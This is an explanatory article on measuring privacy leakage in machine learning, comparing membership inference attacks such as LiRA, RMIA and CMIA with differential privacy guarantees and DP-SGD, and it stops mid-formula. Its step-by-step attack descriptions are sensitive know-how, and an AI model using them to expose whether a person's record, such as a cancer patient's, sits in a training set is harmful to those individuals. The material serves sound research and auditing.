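# Measuring privacy leakage in machine learning: attack success compared with formal guarantees

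## What privacy leakage is and the two ways of measuring it

In machine learning, privacy leakage is what a model's outputs or parameters reveal about particular records in its training data, beyond what could be inferred from the general population. Researchers measure it in two main ways: they attack the model and report how often the attack succeeds, or they prove a limit on how well any attack could do. The two methods can give very different numbers for the same model, and researchers disagree about which to trust.

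Privacy leakage does not include what the general population would reveal. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of an insurer that learns from a medical database that smoking causes cancer, and may then raise a smoker's premiums. They do not count this as a leak of the smoker's data, because the insurer would have reached the same conclusion if the smoker had never taken part. Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, make the same distinction. A model is meant to learn general patterns, and anything an outsider learns about an individual record beyond those patterns is a privacy violation. They also exclude direct leakage, where an intruder reads the training data itself. Encryption and access control can prevent direct leakage, but they cannot prevent an outsider from inferring information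 from the finished model.

### How a model can reveal a patient

Sometimes the fact that a person's record was in the training data is itself private. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts from routine blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. The model was trained on data from cancer patients, so anyone who can establish that a neighbour's blood test was in that data learns that the neighbour has cancer. The same discovery may be harmless if the model was trained on the general population.

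This is possible because models are often slightly more confident about records they trained on than about new ones. Suppose a hospital lets outside users submit a chest X-ray and returns a prediction, say a 78% chance of pneumonia. A user who has a copy of someone's X-ray may need to submit it only once to infer whether the model trained on it, by comparing the model's confidence with the confidence expected from a model that never trained on that image.

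The idea predates its use against neural networks. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, detected individuals who had each contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a pooled sample. Genetics researchers at the time published average gene frequencies for groups of people who shared a disease, assuming that averages were safe. An outsider who had a person's genome could in principle use those averages to tell whether that person belonged to the disease group. According to Dwork and Roth, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by closing public access to such data from the studies they fund.

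### The membership inference game

An attempt to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data is a membership inference attack. To score such attacks, researchers borrow a device from cryptography, a game between a challenger and an attacker. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, gave an early version, and Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, use one much like it:

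1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population.
3. The challenger hands the record to the attacker and keeps the coin secret.
4. The attacker, who can query the model and draw more records from the population, answers "member" or "non-member".
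5. The attacker wins if the answer is right.

Members and non-members come from the same population, so the record alone does not help an attacker guess the coin flip. Yeom and colleagues stress that any advantage over guessing must come from access to the model. The rules of the game therefore prevent facts about the population from counting as leakage.

Small changes to the rules of the game change what the score measures. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) survey these games in *SoK* and distinguish them by how the record is chosen. Choosing it at random measures the average risk, fixing it in advance measures the risk to that one record, and letting the attacker choose it measures the worst case, including outliers. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, describe a game that fixes one record and trains many models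 with and without it. This measures the attack's success on that record, which can differ sharply from its success pooled over a dataset. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on each of seven medical datasets and found near-perfect attacks on a few patients, while the pooled score stayed close to guessing.

An attacker's true positive rate is the share of members it calls members, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it calls members. Most attacks give each record a score and call it a member if the score is above some threshold, so raising the threshold lowers both rates. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

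The area under that curve, the AUC, is the chance that a random member gets a higher attack score than a random non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Carlini and colleagues distrust the AUC and every other average. They give the example of an attack that identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 50.05%, the same as that of a useless attack that has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. They also tested a real attack, which calls a record a member when the model's error on it is low. On an image classifier it was right 60% of the time, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it found no members. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

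Precision is the share of the attacker's "member" calls that are right, and it depends on how common members are. If p is the proportion of members among the people the attacker tests, then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take an attack with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. When half the candidates are members, 99% of its accusations are correct. When one candidate in a hundred is a member, about half are. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report the two rates because p is often unknown. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, insist on precision, because in practice non-members usually far outnumber members.

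### Differential privacy

A proof about all attackers needs a definition of leakage that does not depend on any one of them. The standard definition is differential privacy. It starts from neighbouring datasets, two datasets that are identical except that one contains a single extra record. A randomised training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set E of possible outputs,

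Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

In words, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus an allowance δ. Smaller values are stricter. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and close to 3,000 at ε = 8. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites ε = 8 for private image classifiers of moderate accuracy. δ is normally tiny; Knolle and colleagues set it to one divided by the number of records.

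The guarantee and its ε apply to the training procedure, not to a single finished model. The procedure must contain some randomness, usually noise that the developer adds during training.

Two reported values of ε may also use different definitions of "neighbouring" datasets. Yeom and colleagues replace one record with another, while Modi and colleagues add or remove one, and the choice can change ε by a constant factor. A more practical problem is that one person may supply several records. When δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for a group of k records (Ligett, 2016, *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response*). A patient with five scans in a dataset protected at ε = 1 per scan therefore has a guarantee of only ε = 5, a factor of e⁵, or about 148. In experiments by Knolle and colleagues at ε = 1, attacks on some patients succeeded more often than the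 guarantee would allow for a single record. This did not violate the guarantee, which applied to individual records rather than whole patients.

### Why attacks give a floor and proofs give a ceiling

The game and the definition fit together in one step. Let D contain the target record and D′ omit it, and let E be the set of models that would lead a particular attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left of the inequality is then the attacker's true positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false positive rate. Rearranging gives

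ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) gives this derivation and the corresponding one for correct "non-member" answers. A privacy audit is a test that uses such a derivation to turn an attack's success rates into a lower bound on ε. The algorithm's true ε can't be smaller than this bound, but it could be larger, because a better attacker might achieve higher success rates. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) therefore describes an attack's whole ROC curve as a lower bound on leakage.

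A proof gives an upper bound on leakage. Anything computed from the output of a differentially private algorithm carries the same guarantee, a property called post-processing. An attack is such a computation, so the bound holds for every attacker, including one with unlimited computing power and outside information about the target. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) puts this limit in statistical terms by saying that any test for a record's presence must either raise many false alarms or miss many members.

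The true value, which Modi and colleagues write as ε*, lies between the audited and proven values. For a given δ, it is the smallest ε that satisfies the definition over all neighbouring datasets and all sets of outputs. The audited value is too low when the attacker picks an unrevealing dataset, plants an unrevealing record or applies a poor test. The proven value is too high when the mathematics is loose or the proof assumes the attacker has more access than they do. Standard analyses of private training assume the attacker sees every intermediate version of the model, although a developer may release only the last one. The true value thus depends on the threat model, meaning what the attacker can see, know and control.

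### An example with a known answer

Nobody can normally calculate ε* for a large neural network, but a mechanism that releases a single bit is simple enough to illustrate all three numbers.

Suppose the secret is whether a certain record is in a dataset. A mechanism reports "in" or "out", truthfully with probability 3/4 and otherwise falsely. Survey researchers call this design randomised response. A respondent flips a coin and tells the truth on tails. On heads, a second flip decides the answer. The answer is therefore true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and any respondent can say that an embarrassing answer came from the coin flips.

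The mechanism reports "in" with probability 0.75 if the record is present and 0.25 if it is absent, a ratio of 3. The report "out" gives the same ratio in the other direction, and the mechanism has no other outputs. So ε* is exactly ln 3, about 1.10, with δ = 0. Ligett's lecture gives this result with Dwork and Roth's proof.

An attacker who always believes the report has a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.25, which gives a measured leakage of ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, the true value. If the attacker instead ignores the report half the time and guesses by coin flip, the true positive rate falls to 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625 and the false positive rate rises to 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375. The measured leakage is then ln(0.625/0.375), or about 0.51, which is a valid lower bound but less than half the true value.

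An analyst proving a formal guarantee may not know the probability of a true report and may be able to prove only that it is at most 90%. The worst ratio consistent with that is 0.9/0.1, so the analyst states ε = ln 9, about 2.20. This bound is also correct, but it is twice the true value. A reader who saw only one of the two figures would misjudge the leakage, thinking it much lower than it is from the 0.51 or much higher from the 2.20.

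Even the best attacker can fail to demonstrate the full leakage for lack of data. Suppose the attacker who believes every report plays 500 rounds with the record and 500 without, and observes rates of exactly 0.75 and 0.25. To claim a lower bound with 95% confidence, the attacker must allow for chance by lowering the first rate to about 0.71 and raising the second to about 0.29, which gives a bound of about 0.91.

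A similar loss occurs on the proof side when someone translates ε into attack success. Yeom and colleagues proved that, under ε-differential privacy, an attacker's true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most e^ε − 1. For ε = ln 3 that limit is 2, which is uninformative because two rates can never differ by more than 1. Applying the definition of differential privacy directly to both of the attacker's answers gives a limit of 0.5, which the attacker who believes the report reaches exactly.

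Even when ε* is known, the expected harm also depends on how rare members are. This mechanism's ε is 1.10 regardless, but if one candidate in ten is a member, the best attacker's "member" calls are right only 25% of the time. Jebreel and colleagues call an attack reliable only if its precision is at least 95% at that same rate of membership, so by their standard this mechanism poses no real threat.

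### The positions

Researchers who measure leakage by attack want evidence about the specific model they are testing. Carlini and colleagues describe membership inference as the de facto standard for checking whether a model is private. Modi and colleagues propose that designers try to reduce the audited lower bound alongside the proven limit.

Measuring leakage by proof is meant to give a limit that no future attack can break and that covers unusual people as well as typical ones. Dwork and Roth observe that a technique that exposes "just a few" participants may expose those for whom privacy matters most. The US standards agency NIST has issued advice on judging such proofs, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025).

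Other papers use formal measures that cover less because they are tailored to the data or the attacker. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023), for example, defines privacy only against membership inference attackers. Its definition uses a trade-off curve, which shows the share of members that even the best such attacker must miss at each false positive rate.

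## The case for measuring leakage by attack

An attack can measure leakage from any model that returns an output, including one whose developer added no noise during training and so has no formal guarantee to report. It also requires no change to the model, so a company can run a membership inference attack on a model it has already released. Carlini and colleagues point out that some other tests require changing the training process, such as by planting canaries, which are records added to the training data so that a tester can look for traces of them later.

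The tester can also match the attack to a stated threat model. If a hospital returns only predictions, the attack uses only those, but it can also use the model's parameters if the hospital publishes them. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) shows that the best possible attack needs the parameters when the developer used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small batches of records. Earlier theory had held that the model's error on the record was enough, and *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) still relies on that result.

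Finally, a successful attack demonstrates that a model leaks. If an attacker identifies members of a sensitive dataset and is nearly always right, nobody can attribute the result to a loose mathematical bound, even if the attack exposes only a few people.

### Shadow models and the loss threshold

An attacker who wants to recognise how a model behaves on its training records does not know which records those are. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, solved this problem by having the attacker train several "shadow models" on data like the target's, using the same algorithm or the same commercial service. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, and so can label its outputs "in" or "out" and train a classifier to tell the two apart. The attacker then applies that classifier to the target model's output.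 Later papers often call the shadow models "reference models".

Shokri and colleagues tested this attack on services from Google and Amazon that let customers upload data and query the resulting model, without knowing which learning algorithm either service used. Against models trained on 10,000 retail records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon. Accuracy against Google's models was still 90% when the attacker had only synthetic records. The attacker made these by changing random records and keeping the changes that raised the target model's confidence. On Texas hospital discharge records, the attack's accuracy was above 70%.

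Yeom and colleagues then showed that a much simpler attack came close to that accuracy. Training lowers a model's loss, a measure of its error, on the training records. Their attacker therefore calls a record a member if its loss is below some threshold, and needs no shadow models.

Yeom and colleagues scored attacks by membership advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. When half the candidates are members, it equals twice the accuracy minus one, so an attack that is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2. They proved that the advantage of some attacks grows with overfitting, the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data.

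Models can leak information about their training data without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues also built a malicious training algorithm whose models performed almost as well on new data as ordinary ones, yet revealed exactly who was in the training set. Carlini and colleagues later found that some image classifiers trained without malicious intent had identical gaps between training and test accuracy, but one was 100 times more vulnerable to attack than another. A developer who looked only at the gap would have missed this difference, which is a good reason to run the attack.

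### Why average accuracy gave way to a low false positive rate

Membership advantage and accuracy both average over everyone and weigh missed members and false positives equally. Carlini and colleagues object that the two errors rarely matter equally to an attacker. Someone trying to recover training data loses little by overlooking a member, but each false positive puts a fake record among the results.

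The loss threshold attack was right 60% of the time in one test but found no members at a low false positive rate. The test used a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack would most confidently call members, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. At any false positive rate below 20%, the attack did no better than chance.

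The AUC has a related fault, because more than half of a typical score comes from false positive rates above 50%, where an attack has no practical use. Carlini and colleagues therefore plot the ROC curve on a logarithmic scale to make the low rates visible, and compare attacks at false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.001%.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" reran eight earlier attacks, and their ranking changed. The table gives some of the paper's CIFAR-10 results, with its own attack, LiRA, in the last row.

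| Attack | Accuracy | True positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold, from Yeom and colleagues | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models, from Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Separate loss threshold for each record | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Accusations against outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack on outliers has the lowest accuracy in the table because it makes no confident guess about most records, but it finds more members at the low false positive rate than the other earlier attacks.

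### How LiRA works

Some records are easier to classify than others. A classifier may be confident about a clear photograph of a truck that it never trained on, and unsure about a blurred one that it did train on. A single loss threshold would be wrong about whether each photograph was in the training data. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, instead compares the target model's behaviour on a record with what is normal for that record. It has five steps.

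1. **Train reference models.** The attacker trains many models on random samples from the population, half of them with the record and half without. Carlini and colleagues usually trained 256, arranged so that every record in their data was in exactly half of the training sets. One batch of models could then serve for all the records.
2. **Score the record.** The attacker takes each reference model's confidence p in the record's correct label and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, but the converted scores roughly follow a normal curve.
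3. **Fit two normal curves.** One describes the scores from models that trained on the record, and the other describes the scores from models that did not. Each curve needs a mean and a standard deviation.
4. **Compare likelihoods.** The attacker queries the target model, computes the same score, and divides the height of the "in" curve at that score by the height of the "out" curve.
5. **Set a threshold.** The attacker calls the record a member if the ratio is above a threshold chosen to give the desired false positive rate.

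LiRA uses the likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding it gives the highest true positive rate of any test at a given false positive rate. The lemma assumes that the attacker knows the true distributions over whole models. LiRA replaces these with normal curves fitted to one number per model, so it may not be the best possible attack.

Suppose that, for a certain record, the "in" scores have mean 2, the "out" scores have mean 0, and both have standard deviation 1. A typical model is then 88% confident about the record if it trained on it and 50% confident if it did not. The target model returns a score of 2.5, a confidence of about 92%. That is 0.5 standard deviations from the "in" mean and 2.5 from the "out" mean, so the likelihood ratio is

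exp(−0.5²/2) / exp(−2.5²/2) = e³ ≈ 20.

A member is about 20 times as likely as a non-member to get the score. The probability that the record is a member is 95% if half the candidates are members, but only 17% if one in a hundred is.

The two curves also determine the AUC for this one record. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, give the formula, which they credit to Knolle and colleagues:

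AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)).

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In the example, the AUC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92.

For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker needs a threshold that only one "out" score in a thousand exceeds, which is 3.09. An "in" score exceeds it with probability 1 − Φ(3.09 − 2), so the true positive rate is 13.8%. The target's score of 2.5 is below the threshold, so the attacker would not label it "in", despite odds of 20 to 1. A score at the threshold corresponds to a ratio of about 65.

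An attacker who cared only about accuracy would put the threshold at 1, halfway between the means, and would be right 84% of the time, with a membership advantage of 0.68. The figures 0.92, 84%, 0.68 and 13.8% all describe the same leakage but give quite different impressions of it.

In real models, a record's scores also usually vary less among models that trained on it than among models that did not, as Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026) note in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*. LiRA can use this difference as an additional clue because it fits a separate standard deviation to each curve.

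At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Carlini and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 attack one component at a time to see how much each one added. The loss threshold alone found no members. Using a separate threshold for each record raised the share of members found to 1.7%, and converting the confidences raised it to 1.9%. Fitting normal curves then raised it to 5.6%, and querying flipped and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%.

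LiRA does not require full knowledge of the target model. It worked equally well when the reference models' training data did not overlap with the target's, and it also worked on CIFAR-10 models that someone else had trained and published. Against one of those, the true positive rate fell only from 5% to 4% when the reference models had a different number of layers from the target. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) reports that researchers widely regard LiRA as the closest practical approximation to a record's true vulnerability.

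### How RMIA manages with fewer models

The full version of LiRA is "online", meaning that the attacker trains models on a record after deciding to test it. An "offline" attacker trains all the reference models in advance, without the record, so they have only the "out" curve. The offline version measures how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member. In the example above, only 0.6% of "out" scores are higher than 2.5.

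Both versions need many models, because a few scores are not enough to estimate a standard deviation. Brännvall points out that with eight reference models, the online attacker has about four scores for each curve. RMIA, the attack introduced in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, avoids the problem by comparing the record with other records.

The attacker divides the target model's confidence in the record by the average confidence of the reference models. If the target model is 90% confident and the reference models average 60%, the ratio is 1.5. The attacker computes the same ratio for many other records from the population that were not in the training data. The membership score is the share of these ratios that the record's ratio exceeds, either by any amount or by some chosen factor. If it exceeds 990 out of 1,000 by any amount, the score is 0.99, and a threshold at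 that level should give a false positive rate of about 1%.

This takes fewer models because the attacker needs only an average for each record. The attacker uses population records to judge what is unusual, and each of these requires a few queries and no training. In one experiment, 2,500 population records gave almost the same AUC as 25,000.

The reference models do not need to have trained on the record either. Training on a record usually raises a model's confidence in it, so the attacker scales up the average confidence of the "out" models to make up for the missing "in" models. The attacker can therefore reuse one or two existing models for every record.

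With a single reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA reached an AUC of 0.69, against 0.53 for offline LiRA. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, RMIA found 1.2% of members and LiRA found 0.5%. With 127 reference models, RMIA's AUC rose only to 0.72, but it found 4.2% of members at the same false positive rate. One or two reference models are enough for a good AUC, but the share of members found at a low false positive rate, which is the metric Carlini and colleagues recommend, still improves with many more.

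The paper introducing RMIA claims that it beats LiRA at any compute budget. Later comparisons support this when there are few reference models but contradict it when there are many. Brännvall shows that the two attacks are opposite extremes of one family, with RMIA estimating a single quantity for each record and LiRA estimating four. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, the simpler attacks did better at low false positive rates with 8 reference models, and the more complex ones did better with 254. The more complex attacks overtook the simpler ones at around 32 to 64 reference models.

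Niu and colleagues, however, also used 254 models and found that RMIA did better than LiRA. On CIFAR-100, RMIA identified 10.4% of members without a single false positive, and LiRA identified 7.6%. This condition is stricter than the false positive rates of 1% and 0.1% in Brännvall's comparison, but that may not explain the difference. In *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used a rate of 0.001% on the same dataset, and LiRA identified 23.2% of members to RMIA's 10.7%. They attacked a different kind of network, and which attack does better may depend on such details. A tester who can train hundreds of models has good reason to run both.

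### The strongest attacks of 2025 and 2026

Du, Li and colleagues improved on LiRA, which judges each record separately, with a cascading attack called CMIA. It first runs an ordinary attack to find records that are almost certainly members. It then trains new reference models on the assumption that those records are members, which makes the models resemble the target more closely, and uses them to judge the remaining records. After several rounds on CIFAR-100, CMIA reached a true positive rate of 36.7% at a 0.001% false positive rate, compared with 23.2% for LiRA. CMIA took about 71 hours on eight A100 processors, while LiRA took 10.

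CMIA requires training models after the attacker knows which records to test. For an attacker who must train them beforehand, the same paper proposes PMIA, which estimates the missing "in" curve from similar records that the reference models did train on. On CIFAR-100, PMIA identified 5.9% of members at the same false positive rate, about twice RMIA's 2.7%.

*Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same university, reduces the computation needed. Its attack, IMIA, trains reference models to copy the target's outputs, whereas earlier attacks trained them independently. The copies serve as "out" models, and further training on selected records turns them into "in" models. Their scores vary less than those of independent models, so the attacker needs fewer of them. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, IMIA's true positive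 rate was more than nine times PMIA's at a 0.001% false positive rate, with 5% of the computation. PMIA had found only 0.17% of members there in the earlier paper, so IMIA's rate may still be low.

In September 2026 Niu and colleagues combined LiRA and RMIA in an attack called PL-MIA. It computes LiRA's likelihood ratio and compares it with the ratios of population records, as RMIA does. RMIA counts a narrow win over another record the same as a large one, whereas PL-MIA takes account of the margin. On CIFAR-100 it identified 13.2% of members with no false positives, compared with RMIA's 10.4%. The AUC rose only from 0.915 for the best earlier attack to 0.921, so the improvement would be easy to miss from the AUC alone.

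Niu and colleagues did not compare PL-MIA with CMIA, PMIA or IMIA, so we cannot say which attack is strongest. The best choice also depends on how much computing power the tester has available and whether the attacker may train on the records in question. On one CIFAR-100 model, replacing LiRA with CMIA raised the measured leakage by more than half, so an attack test can miss leakage that a later attack will find.

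### Attribute inference, reconstruction and extraction

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of leakage, and contrasts it with stronger attacks that recover part or all of a training record.

In **attribute inference**, the attacker knows part of a record and tries to infer the rest, for example by guessing a patient's genotype from other medical details. Yeom and colleagues measure the attack's success by how much better it works on people in the training data than on others from the same population. A link that holds for the whole population, such as one between a gene and a visible trait, therefore does not count as leakage. They also proved that any attacker with an advantage at attribute inference can be converted into one with an advantage at membership inference, but they had no similar result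 in the other direction.

**Reconstruction** attacks try to recover a whole record. The copy may be imperfect, so the tester has to decide how close it must be to count as a success. The tester also has to decide what the attacker knows at the start, and two testers can easily make different choices. Jälkö and colleagues prefer membership inference for measuring leakage, partly because its rules are much more standardised than those of reconstruction or attribute inference.

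An **extraction** attack succeeds if it recovers individual training examples, which is a particular concern with language models. The attacker can generate many candidates and use a membership test to pick out the real ones. Almost all the candidates are fake, so even with a small false positive rate, the fakes that pass the test could far outnumber the real examples.

Some other attacks reveal facts that do not belong to any particular record. Model inversion, for instance, recovers the typical features of a class, such as what its members look like on average. Shokri and colleagues distinguish it from membership inference because it does not produce an actual training record.

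### What an attack test costs

Training reference models takes more computation than any other part of the attack. Du and colleagues, in their paper on imitation, estimate that one run of LiRA on CIFAR-10 takes about six days on a single A100 processor with the official code. They say that many researchers therefore compare new attacks with a smaller version of LiRA that uses 64 or 128 models, which makes the new attacks look better than they are. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds LiRA weaker in realistic conditions. For routine monitoring, it suggests instead using the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss, which takes less computation and closely tracked LiRA's success. The ratio may be a useful warning sign, but it describes the model as a whole and cannot identify an exposed individual.

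The tester also needs data similar to the target model's training data. When Carlini and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model using reference models trained on images of the same kinds of objects from another source, the attack's true positive rate at low false positive rates fell. A hospital testing its own model already has suitable data, but an outsider may not.

Choosing a threshold raises a similar difficulty, because a tester who knows the true members can pick the best one, while a real attacker has to estimate it from reference models. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026), LiRA's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 74% with the tester's threshold and 67% with the attacker's.

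Other choices by the tester can make leakage look worse than it is. Most experiments draw all their training sets from one fixed pool of data, often using half the pool each time. Jälkö and colleagues show that this makes the models too similar, so their scores vary less than they would if each training set were a fresh sample from the population. As a result, the "in" and "out" curves look narrower and easier to tell apart than they should.

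If all the variation in scores in the worked example came from the choice of training data, using half the pool would halve the variance and shrink the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.71. The AUC would appear to be 0.98 instead of 0.92, and the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate would appear to be 40% instead of 13.8%. The error would be smaller in practice, because some of the variation comes from randomness in the training algorithm and does not shrink in this way. Jälkö and colleagues give corrections for both cases.

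Testers usually pool the scores of many people and apply one threshold to all of them, because measuring a 0.1% false positive rate for one person takes thousands of models. The false positive rate is then 0.1% on average, but it may be much higher for some people and almost zero for others. Two training methods can spread these errors differently, so the less private method may appear more private when they are compared at the same pooled rate. Testers can correct this by comparing each score with the "out" curve for the same record, which is the distribution of scores from models trained without it, as offline LiRA does.

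## The case for measuring leakage by proof

A proof limits what any attacker could learn from a model, including attackers using methods not yet invented. An attack test cannot set such a limit, because a later attack may find leakage that the test missed, as CMIA did after LiRA. A guarantee proved in 2016 still holds today if the proof was correct and the training program implemented the algorithm in the proof.

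### What a guarantee covers

The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD, in the form given by Abadi, McMahan and colleagues in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). They assume an attacker who knows the training method, has the model's parameters and may even control all the training data except the record under attack. The last assumption has some basis in practice, because anyone can contribute to a crowdsourced dataset. If a hospital tests its prediction service against attackers who see only predictions, and later publishes the model's parameters, the test results no longer apply, but a guarantee against the stronger attacker still does.

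The guarantee also holds whatever else the attacker knows. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the Massachusetts governor's medical records in a database without names by matching gender, zip code and birth date against public voter rolls. Near and colleagues use this case in the 2023 draft of their NIST guidelines to show why removing names is not enough. The publisher of a dataset can't foresee what other data outsiders will find, but differential privacy doesn't require the publisher to do so. It compares a model trained with a record to one trained without it, and the attacker's outside knowledge is the same in both cases.

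The definition applies to all pairs of neighbouring datasets, so every record gets the same limit, including that of a patient with a rare disease. A good pooled score on an attack test does not provide this assurance. Knolle and colleagues showed this with attacks that were near-perfect on a few patients.

Because of post-processing, the developer can compress a private model, fine-tune it on other data or build a product on it without further loss of privacy for the original records. The guarantee also extends to repeated releases, a property called composition. If a hospital trains a new model on the same records every year at ε = 0.5, the total ε after four years is at most 2. Attack tests have no comparable rule, and two models that each pass a test might still expose a patient when someone compares their outputs. However, composition covers only private releases. Near and colleagues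 warn in the draft that it does not limit the risk from exact statistics that an organisation publishes from the same data.

### How DP-SGD works

In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the training program takes a small batch of records and computes a gradient for it, which gives the change to each parameter that would most quickly reduce the model's error on the batch. The program changes the parameters a little in that direction and repeats the process with another batch. DP-SGD limits how much any one record can affect each step, and hides what remains under random noise:

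1. **Sample.** The program puts each record in the batch independently with a small probability q, such as 1%.
2. **Clip.** It computes a separate gradient g for each record in the batch. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C by dividing it by ‖g‖/C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to one fifth of its size, and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
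3. **Add noise.** It sums the clipped gradients and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. The number σ is called the noise multiplier.
4. **Update.** It divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size and uses the result to change the parameters.
5. **Repeat.** It does this for T steps, while a procedure called a privacy accountant keeps track of the total loss of privacy.

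The proof depends on clipping, which ensures that one record can move the sum of the gradients by at most C. If σ = 4, the noise in any direction has a standard deviation of 4C. Without clipping, an unusual record could have an enormous gradient, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide the record.

The model can still learn because many records move its parameters in the same direction. Very large batches suit private training because dividing by the batch size shrinks the noise. At σ = 4, the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient has a standard deviation of 4% of C for a batch of 100 records, and 0.04% for a batch of 10,000.

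Sampling adds protection because the attacker does not know which steps used the record. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, give the standard formula. A step that is ε-differentially private for the batch is private for the whole dataset with parameter

ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

If ε = 1 and q = 1%, this is about 0.017. The formula requires the program to sample at random as described. Abadi and colleagues note that programs usually shuffle the data and cut it into batches because this is faster, but their proof assumes independent sampling. A developer who shuffles but quotes this proof is stating a guarantee for a different algorithm.

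Ordinary training has no finite ε under this kind of analysis. Suppose training adds no noise and the attacker sees the model after every step. If the batch contains the target record, the parameters can move to a point they could not have reached without it. The probability of reaching that point is positive with the record and zero without it, so the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite, even when batches are chosen at random. A company that has already trained a model this way has to rely on attack tests or train it again.

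### How the losses of all the steps add up

A training run may have thousands of steps, and each one reveals a little about the training data. The simplest way to bound the total leakage is to add up the values of ε, but the resulting bound is far too pessimistic. Abadi and colleagues consider a run of 10,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. Simple addition gives an ε of more than 200, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

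Addition assumes the worst case at every step. But the noise sometimes makes the result look as if the record was present and sometimes as if it was absent, and much of this evidence cancels out. The strong composition theorem, an older result, accounts for this cancellation and gives ε = 9.34, but it does not use the exact shape of the noise. The moments accountant, introduced by Abadi and colleagues, does use it and gives ε = 1.26. This lowers the bound on the probability ratio from about 11,000 to 3.5 for the same algorithm.

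The moments accountant starts from the privacy loss of an outcome, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability with the record in the data to its probability without the record. The loss is random because the outcome is random. The accountant tracks certain averages of the loss, called log moments, whose bounds add up across steps. It converts the total to ε and δ only at the end, which avoids losing precision by converting at every step.

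**Rényi differential privacy** turns this bookkeeping into a definition of its own. An algorithm M satisfies it with parameters α > 1 and ρ if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′,

(1/(α − 1)) × ln E[(Pr[M(D) = y] / Pr[M(D′) = y])^(α − 1)] ≤ ρ,

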